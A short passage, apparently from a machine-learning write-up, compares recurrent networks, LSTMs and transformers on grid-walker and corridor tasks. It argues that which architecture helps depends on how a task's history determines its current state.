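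No architecture has been best in every test. In experiments that measured different things, recurrent networks didn't isolate the grid walker's position, but LSTMs were more consistent than transformers in the corridor. Attention makes it easy to average past moves, while recurrent memory suits a state that the network has to update after each move. Which design helps may therefore depend on how the task's history determines its current state.
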